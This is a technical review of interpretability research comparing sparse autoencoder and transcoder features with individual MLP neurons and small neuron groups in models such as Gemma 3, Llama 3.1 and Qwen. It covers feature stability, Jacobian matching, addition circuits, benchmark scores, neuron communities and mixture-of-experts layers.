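Two SAE training runs often find different features, although a feature that corresponds to something in the model should appear in both. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and differing only in random seed, shared only 30% of their features.

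Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this test with pairs of TopK transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A feature recurs if the other run has a feature with a cosine above 0.7 to it on both the encoder and decoder sides. Their counts give these percentages:

| Dictionary size | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
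|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% | 78% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% | 62% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% | 48% |

Neuron features are far more likely to recur than other features. Making the dictionary 32 times larger only raised the number of recurring features from 9,800 to 22,000, so most of the added features were specific to one run. But the last column also falls as the dictionary grows, and at a million features, just over half of the recurring features don't match a neuron.

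JumpReLU transcoders are a bigger exception. One with 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 features that recurred across two independent runs. Even if every neuron feature recurred, about 54,000 other features did too. Shabalin and Piotrowski state in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer. Their JumpReLU results don't support that claim, and they leave these 54,000 features for future work.

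A feature that doesn't recur across runs may still reflect real structure. Suppose a layer uses every direction in a plane. One run might cover the plane with features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets span the same plane, but the highest cosine between a feature in one and a feature in the other is 0.5, so no feature would count as recurring. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features that changed between runs still reflected low-dimensional subspaces that stayed the same. But the unstable features individually contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and most of that contribution came from the stable ones.

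### Matching the layer's response to small changes

A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly but compute it differently than the layer does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. One input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, appears repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learns a feature that detects this whole input and writes the whole output, so each of the first three output coordinates depends on all three input coordinates.

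The difference is visible in the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how fast each output coordinate changes as each input coordinate changes. In the toy block from the beginning, with input (1, 2), neuron A is on and neuron B is off. A small increase in the first input coordinate doesn't change the layer's output, while an increase of 0.1 in the second adds (0.1, 0.1) to it. Both rows of the Jacobian are therefore (0, 1).

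Each entry of that matrix is one of neuron A's output weights times one of its input weights. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of such matrices over all the active neurons. A transcoder's Jacobian is a similar sum over active features, with decoder directions in place of output weights and encoder directions in place of input weights. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the two Jacobians by treating each as a list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity.

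In Olah's example, the real Jacobian on the first three coordinates has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorizing feature's Jacobian has all equal entries. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is 0.58, even though the outputs agree.

For Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine of about 0.3 between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. It was still about 0.3 when they kept only the neuron features, but fell to about 0.05 when they kept only the non-neuron features. Five other Gemma transcoders gave similar results in late layers, except that the non-neuron features did better in the last few.

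The cosine of 0.3 is low partly because a transcoder can't match the layer's whole Jacobian. With 47 features active, the transcoder's Jacobian can respond to at most 47 independent input directions, while the real layer's can respond to many more. But when limited to the same number of active units, the most active neurons still scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers.

The comparison may favour neurons by construction, since the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. Suppose a single feature of the text is spread equally over ten neurons with perpendicular input weights and perpendicular output vectors. A transcoder feature that described this signal perfectly would have a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with the layer's Jacobian. Ten features that each copied one neuron would together have a cosine of 1, because they would also reproduce how the layer responds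 to nine other kinds of change that don't occur in this text.

Olah similarly expects that if superposition spreads a feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian will have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help represent. He concludes that researchers shouldn't try to match the Jacobian perfectly. The low score of the other features is therefore good evidence that they don't reproduce the layer's neuron-by-neuron response, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use what they describe.

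### Distance from the random start

Training moved neuron features much further than it moved most others. In the TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder directions of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting points. The other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting points, and some stayed above 0.8. Neuron features fire more often and so receive more training, but this doesn't fully explain the difference.

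Part of the gap follows from the definition of a neuron feature. A random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to every neuron, so a feature can't stay close to it and also reach a cosine of 0.7 with a neuron. If the starting direction were exactly perpendicular to the neuron, the feature's final cosine with its starting direction could be at most 0.71. This explains why no neuron feature stayed very close to its starting direction, but not why the typical one ended up almost perpendicular to it.

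In the JumpReLU transcoder, however, most features that still fired had moved a long way, even those that didn't match a neuron. The features that had stayed close were mainly dead.

Features that stay close to their random starting directions can still be useful. The constrained SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained ones. The exact direction of a feature that barely moves is probably arbitrary, but the dictionary as a whole can carry useful information.

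### Addition and line breaks

The clearest test on a known mechanism concerns addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model represents a sum as positions on several circles. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10, and all even numbers share one on the circle with period 2. The model uses the same mechanism to answer "What month is six months after August?" It computes 14, then converts it to February.

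Much of this computation happens in the layer 18 MLP. Feucht and colleagues found a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that carries the sum, then picked out the 28 neurons whose write directions keep more than 40% of their length when projected onto it. A random direction would keep about 6%. Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead, more than 14,000 of them, left accuracy at 86%.

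Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to the features of three transcoders for this layer. In the widest Llama Scope transcoder, the rule selected 87 features. Of these, 63 had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with one of the 28 neurons and activated similarly to that neuron across pairs of numbers. The other 24 matched less well, especially on the encoder side.

They then subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's real output:

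| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 weaker matches | No noticeable change |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 weaker matches are probably artifacts of incomplete training. However, removing them along with the 63 close matches lowered accuracy to 30.6%, 45 points lower than removing the 63 alone. The close matches clearly matter for addition, but this further drop shouldn't have happened if the other 24 did nothing. One possible explanation is that the 24 carry part of the signal, and the model can still recover the sum until enough of that signal is gone.

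A second case is features that fire at particular distances from the start of a line. Researchers had found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they help the model predict line breaks. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest examples each matched a single neuron that fired most at about the same position in the line. A looser search through all layers found 142 candidates, but only 27 passed the encoder test for a neuron match. However, that search counted any feature with a single peak, even a broad one.

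### What the starting point contributes

Neuron initialization starts each encoder direction at one of a neuron's input directions, plus a little noise, rather than at random. This raised the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to a neuron from 11% to 92%. Since many features in TopK transcoders barely move during training, much of that increase must be left over from initialization.

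The decoder result is stronger evidence because Shabalin and Piotrowski set all the decoder directions to zero at the start, so any alignment with the neurons' write directions had to develop during training. The share of features whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron's rose from 12% to 93%. Once a feature's input direction roughly matches a neuron's, training tends to give it a roughly similar output.

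But the match is often loose. In a comparison of transcoders with 32 active features per token, only 30% of features passed a cut-off of 0.6 on both the encoder and decoder sides after neuron initialization, compared with 8% after a random start. Another 68% passed only on the encoder side.

The number of neuron features therefore depends partly on choices made in training the transcoder. Those choices can also make the count too low, because a transcoder may fail to find some neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this by training ordinary gated MLP layers to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A student layer with the same design and number of neurons could have copied the original perfectly, yet only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in the student at a cut-off of 0.7. When the student had half as many neurons, 28.2% had a match, and when it had a quarter as many, 6.3% did. Neurons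 with larger typical activations were much more likely to have a match.

### SAEs on the MLP output and the residual stream

All these results come from transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer, and copying the layer's neurons is a natural way to do that. An SAE only has to reconstruct an activation vector, and it can use any directions that do so sparsely.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared the two methods in a model where the right answer is known. They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on each token. This limit made the neurons much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer, and it made each MLP output a sum of exactly eight write directions.

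They then trained a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For every neuron, they found the feature whose decoder direction best matched its write direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, while about 0.24 would be expected from random directions. The transcoder also beat the SAE when its sparsity rule differed from the model's own, so its advantage doesn't depend on exactly matching the layer's form.

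An SAE on the MLP output may therefore miss neurons even when they are the true sparse units. The experiment can't show whether an ordinary model's neurons are the right units, because Korznikov and colleagues forced the neurons they tested to specialize. They also trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. A transcoder that copied those 1,024 neurons would be faithful to the layer, but its features would be polysemantic.

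In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski report a smaller test, for which they trained two MLP-output SAEs on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 262,144 features. An SAE's input and output are the same vector, so they compared both the encoder and the decoder of each feature with the neurons' write directions. At a looser cut-off of 0.5, they found that 4.39% of features matched a neuron, and these accounted for 19.2% of activations. Matching features were again more stable, with 83.4% recurring in the other SAE, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

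The transcoder results do not cover SAEs trained on the residual stream. Such an SAE receives the sum of many layers' outputs, so results for a single MLP layer can't be carried over to it. The closest evidence is still the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, in which 82% of features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. The transcoder results also don't show whether features align with the residual stream's coordinate axes, because features that match single neurons line up with those neurons' write directions, which aren't coordinate axes.

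### Comparison with the 92% of 2023

In Nanda's one-layer model, 92% of SAE features were dense, meaning spread over many neurons. That percentage counts every feature equally, however rarely it fires, so it is consistent with neuron features accounting for over half of activations.

Nanda's cut-off for a dominant neuron, 35% of the squared weight, corresponds to a cosine of 0.59, almost the same as the 0.6 used for transcoders. Between 3.9% and 7.9% of his features passed it, compared with 8.9% for Gemma 3 4B, so most features in both dictionaries don't match single neurons. Nanda didn't report what share of activations his neuron-aligned features produced. If they made up 7.9% of the features and fired 12 times as often as the rest, as in Gemma 3 4B, they would account for about half of all activations.

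The difference is larger when measured as a share of neurons instead of features. Without its ultra-rare features, Nanda's dictionary had about 3.2 features per neuron, and at most a quarter of the neurons could have had a feature of their own. The smallest TopK transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B also had 3.2 features per neuron, but 78% of that layer's neurons had a feature whose decoder matched their write direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

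Layer depth or neuron gating could explain this gap. The Gemma layer is two thirds of the way through a 34-layer model, and neuron features are usually less common in early layers. In a one-layer model, the only MLP layer is both the first and the last. Gemma's neurons are gated, while Nanda's were not.

The methods also differ. Nanda trained an SAE on the MLP activations with a penalty on total activation, which can tilt features away from the neuron axes even when the neurons are unrelated. His SAE also had to reconstruct the dimensions that the down-projection discards, so some of his dense features might have matched a neuron if he had compared write directions. Training a transcoder on his one-layer model would show how much of the gap comes from the method rather than the model.

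## Neurons and small groups of neurons used as a dictionary

In the later layers of many models, most of the transcoder features active on a typical token are copies of neurons. A researcher could therefore use the layer's own neurons as the dictionary instead of a transcoder. This needs no training, and the full set of neurons has no reconstruction error. But neurons are awkward to compare with learned features because nearly every neuron has a nonzero value on every token.

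### Making neurons comparable with features

To make the comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski first split each neuron by sign, as they did when matching features to neurons. They then keep only the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. For example, if five neurons have the values (5, −4, 0.3, −0.1, 2) and k is 2, the first neuron's positive side has an activation of 5, the second neuron's negative side has an activation of 4, and everything else is zero. They recommend a k of around 64.

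Keeping the top k neurons works better than keeping every neuron above a fixed cut-off, because neurons' values grow with depth in some models. In Qwen 3, the smallest value in the top k is about ten times larger in late layers than in early ones. A single cut-off would therefore keep too few neurons in the early layers or too many in the late ones.

### Neurons on a benchmark for SAEs

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, scored neurons on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. They tested raw neurons and a version that keeps only the ten largest values on each token. They didn't split neurons by sign, so a neuron with a large negative value counts as off in the second version. The SAEs in the comparison take the MLP output. These are some of the scores for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

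| Units | Automated interpretability | Probing accuracy | Separating linked concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.104 |
| Neurons, all values | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.041 |
| Neurons, top ten | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.045 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.004 |

The first score measures how well a language model, given a written description of a unit, can predict where that unit fires. The second is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only a few units to detect a property such as sentiment. The third measures how well the units separate two concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

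The top ten neurons score within 0.01 of the SAE features on automated interpretability, and the same is true in Llama 3.1 8B. Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over neurons.

The last row weakens that conclusion, because a model with random weights scores only about 0.1 below the SAE on interpretability and beats the top ten neurons on probing. A probing accuracy near 0.8 is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. On the third test, the SAE scores about four times as high as the neurons, though Ye and colleagues warn that this test is very unstable.

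One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. Nine of the top-ten neurons, nine of the SAE features and 11 of the transcoder features responded to a concept rather than a surface pattern such as a particular word. Another 32 of the neurons, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features had no clear meaning. The neurons and SAE features were about equally readable in this test, partly because most of each had no clear meaning.

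Despite the similar scores, the methods often found different units. In the same layer, 66% of transcoder features had a cosine below 0.3 with every neuron's write direction, and only 3.2% had a cosine above 0.9. The 66% figure is probably too high, because Ye and colleagues looked for the largest *positive* cosine. A feature that copies a neuron's negative side has a cosine near −1 with that neuron, so they would have counted it as unmatched.

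Neurons with a close transcoder match were easier to interpret than those without one. Of 50 matched neurons, 27 had no clear meaning, compared with 41 of 50 unmatched ones. The transcoder seems to have copied the more interpretable neurons.

### Matching the output and matching the predictions

Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLP layers with pruned neurons or with transcoders, and measured the damage by fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and KL divergence. FVU is the squared error in the layer's output divided by the output's variance. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones.

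An approximation with a lower squared error can change the model's predictions more. Suppose the true output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second coordinate. The approximation (6, 1) has a squared error of 16 but leaves the predictions unchanged, while (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses all the information the later layers use.

Without correction, pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons' FVU was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is probably because the model applies an extra normalization after the MLP layer.

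They then trained a linear map for each layer to adjust the pruned output. This correction brought the neurons' KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the neurons' FVU stayed substantially higher. Adding more trained terms reduced the FVU but not the KL divergence. The same pattern held in other models. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

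However, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear maps partly to reduce KL divergence, and they don't report doing the same for the transcoders. Some of the neurons' advantage could come from this training. A fairer test would add the same kind of trained map to each transcoder.

### Probing and word pairs

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons with transcoder features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting sentiment, toxicity or a programming language. For each task, they picked the neuron or feature whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on it alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.883 for neurons and 0.843 for transcoder features. Across nine comparisons in different models, neurons did better on 70 to 87 of the tasks, transcoder features did better on 6 to 18, and the rest were tied. The gap narrowed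 when the classifier could use more neurons or features.

The neurons' weak activations may explain part of this result, since small values can help a classifier even if no one can interpret them. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the neurons in this test as pruned but call them dense in one caption, which would mean that the classifier also used the small values. In Ye and colleagues' test, keeping only the top ten neurons lowered probing accuracy from 0.827 to 0.768.

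The tasks that transcoders won were consistently about word pairs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, half the examples contained the pair, and the other half contained only one of the two words in that position. The researchers looked for the best single unit in the first six layers.

Classifiers that used a single neuron often did fairly well. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, their average AUC was 0.891, compared with 0.988 for classifiers that used a single transcoder feature. With eight units per classifier, the averages were 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for transcoder features.

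The researchers then checked whether the text that activated the chosen unit most strongly contained the word pair. It did for 75.6% of the pairs when the unit was a transcoder feature, and for none when it was a neuron. The two tests can differ this much because a classifier only has to separate one set of examples from another. A neuron that responds to government benefits could separate "social security" from "airport security" and still activate most strongly on "food stamps".

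The 75.6% comes from one family of transcoders, Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once matched 21.7% of the pairs, while an ordinary TopK transcoder matched only 2.6% and neurons 0.6%. A large dictionary has room for features this specific, but whether a transcoder learns them depends heavily on its training. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents word pairs this way.

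### Strong and weak activations

A neuron's strongest activations are much easier to interpret than its weaker ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten text excerpts for one unit, ten for another and one further excerpt, and asked which unit it belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activation strengths.

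This helps explain why neurons scored far below SAE features in Paulo and colleagues' automated tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski say their results explain the gap but don't eliminate it. A neuron with a clear meaning at its highest activations can still fire weakly on many unrelated inputs, which a description based on its top examples will miss.

Researchers also disagree about how varied a neuron's activations can be before it has more than one meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an essay arguing that most neurons have one main job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that, in a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he found that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job and about another 7% had two related jobs.

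Cammarata argues, for example, that an image-model neuron firing on both cat faces and car fronts detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Researchers had long treated it as a mixture of unrelated things. Another neuron, in a language model, responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", and he counts these as one family of related patterns too. Neel Nanda objected that this definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

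Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Better tools account for some of the increase, but the two figures are probably not based on the same standard. Nanda is also concerned that these interpretations may be incomplete, since a neuron whose main function is known could still do something else in combination with other neurons.

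For some purposes, knowing a neuron's main role may be enough. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 27B impossible puzzles and repeatedly rejected its answers, which led it to write distressed replies. Without training a dictionary, they found 41 neurons related to apology and distress and edited the model to multiply each one's output by −4. The share of conversations with a high distress rating fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness stayed the same.

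### Concepts on a few neurons

A concept without a neuron of its own might still be represented by a small group of neurons. In the word-pair results, for example, using eight neurons instead of one in the fifth layer of Gemma 3 4B raised the average AUC from 0.871 to 0.984. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied this possibility in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by training classifiers that could use only k neurons and varying k.

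Shabalin and Piotrowski describe three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that are active when the model translates the Russian word for "red". One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on similar-sounding tokens such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". No single neuron picks out "red", but a sum of neurons can. For example, if the first neuron has the value 5 on "red" and "transparent", and the second has the value 5 on "red" and "blue", their sum is 10 on "red" and 5 on the other two words. A threshold of 7 then picks out "red" alone.

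A TopK transcoder for this layer had two features whose top examples contained only the token "red", and neither feature corresponded to just one neuron. One feature's decoder had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its closest neuron and 0.85 with its best combination of four, and the other's had 0.58 and 0.78. For a random direction in this model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream, the best combination of four neurons would reach only about 0.15, so both features are close to small groups of neurons.

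A sparse combination of neurons differs from an arbitrary direction, even though neither matches a single neuron. A researcher can describe a four-neuron combination with four neuron numbers and four weights, and can look at each neuron's top examples to see what it contributes. An arbitrary direction in the MLP activations of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 weights, none of which matters much alone. The sparsity of a combination also depends on the neuron axes. A random rotation of the MLP activations would spread a four-neuron combination over all 10,240 coordinates, while an arbitrary direction would be about as spread out as before.

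Restricting the dictionary to small groups of neurons still leaves room for a huge number of concepts. A layer with 10,240 neurons has over 400 trillion groups of four.

It is harder to tell how many concepts the model stores this way. In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 neurons from layer 22 and sorted each neuron's strongest activations into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw examples from two clusters of the same neuron and had to say which cluster a new example came from. It was right 93% of the time, about the same as when transcoder features defined the clusters.

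The researchers then replaced each cluster's examples with top examples from the four other neurons most closely associated with that cluster. Claude was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a few other neurons often indicate which of a polysemantic neuron's meanings applies to a given token, but far from always.

### Factoring the MLP activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for small groups of neurons directly. They collect the MLP activations for many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

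A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, given as weights on the neurons. Y lists how strongly each feature is present on each token. The weights in Z can have either sign, but the entries of Y can't be negative, so features can only be added to a token's activations, not subtracted from them. The algorithm alternates between updating Z and Y. To make the features sparse, it keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, a small percentage of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

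Suppose three neurons have the values (4, 1, 0) on "Monday", (4, 0, 1) on "Tuesday" and (8, 2, 0) on another "Monday". Two features reproduce these values exactly. The first is (4, 1, 0), with strengths 1, 0 and 2 on the three tokens, and the second is (4, 0, 1), with strengths 0, 1 and 0.

Shafran and colleagues found this structure on a larger scale in the features for weekdays. The features share a core set of neurons, like the first neuron in the example, and each day also has its own neurons that promote or suppress more specific concepts. The "Monday" feature therefore matches no single neuron, but the neurons it shares with "Tuesday" show how the two are related.

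An SAE's loss limits how many features are active on a token, but a feature can use any number of neurons. Matrix factorization with the extra step instead limits how many neurons each feature uses.

Shafran and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, with 100 to 400 features per layer. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the text that activated it most, then wrote new sentences that did or didn't express the description. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the sentences that expressed their description. The features did as well as or better than those of public SAEs trained on the MLP output, and better than those of SAEs of the same size trained on the same MLP activations. They were also better than the SAEs' features at steering the model's text toward a concept.

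The small SAEs were a weak baseline, because their training was unstable and Shafran and colleagues think more tuning would have improved them. The method also imposes the sparsity, so the results can't show that the model itself stores concepts on small groups of neurons. They do show that features restricted to a fraction of the neurons can be as useful as unrestricted ones. The groups are small only relative to the layer, since 1% of a Llama 3.1 8B layer is 143 neurons.

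### Neuron communities

Groups can also span several layers. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that repeatedly matter together, without choosing any behaviours in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, multiply each neuron's value at the last token by the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, ignoring sign.
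2. Connect two neurons if they appear together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities on ten million new prompts by setting neurons to zero.

A community passes on a prompt if removing it changes the prediction substantially, and if keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers leaves the prediction nearly unchanged. The researchers always keep a few neurons that matter for more than 20% of prompts. They also check that removing all the neurons in those layers except these few, including the community, changes the prediction. Otherwise, a community could pass just because its layers did nothing on that prompt.

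One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On random prompts ending in "an", removing these six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the always-important neurons, while removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053.

The six neurons largely duplicate one another. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, and the most important neuron could perform much of the group's function alone. An experiment that removed neurons one at a time would therefore have missed the whole group. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

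Unlike the "red" combination, the "an" community has one neuron per layer, so within each layer the behaviour lies on a single neuron's axis. A dictionary for one MLP layer would include only one of its six neurons. A feature in a later residual-stream SAE could reflect the activity of all six without closely matching any of them.

At least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled communities. On 8.7% of prompts, a single community passed for at least four layers at once, and on 3.3%, for at least twelve. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer passed on 6.7% of prompts. Many communities handle fairly simple behaviour, such as completing common phrases (42% of those classified) or making a particular token less likely (20%), but some do addition or multiplication.

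Even on the prompts counted as explained, a community accounts only for what certain layers contribute. For the other 90%, the search found no small group that passed the test for even one layer. Some of those predictions may depend on thousands of neurons, but the method can also miss small groups, because it covers only the last token, leaves out the final two layers and assigns each neuron to one community at a time. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

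### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models have far more neurons than the models discussed so far. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each in every layer, plus a larger shared expert that is used for every token. That makes about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as in Gemma 3 4B.

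With more neurons, each can be more specific. In the word-pair test, the best routed neuron's top example contained the pair for 20.1% of pairs, compared with 0% in Gemma 3 4B, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder with 262,144 features, and 75.6% for Gemma Scope 2 features.

A transcoder then has little room to add anything. Each layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so one feature per neuron and sign would fill a typical transcoder of 262,144 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one of its layers to test whether the features would match neurons in this way. With random initialization, only 15.8% of features matched a neuron, and only 25.6% of neurons had a matching feature. Initializing the encoder with the neurons' input directions raised these figures to 30.7% and 44.0%. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features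 as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out most transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

The evidence on how these models use their neurons is still preliminary. In attribution graphs for 23 short prompts in Gemma 4, one or two experts accounted for most of the routed experts' influence in a layer. But in most layers, the routed experts together had no more influence than the shared expert, whose neurons seem to be largely polysemantic. Shilov and colleagues also cite a November 2026 study by Curt Tigges and others at Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and showed that short descriptions of the model's neurons could be used to predict when they would be strongly active.
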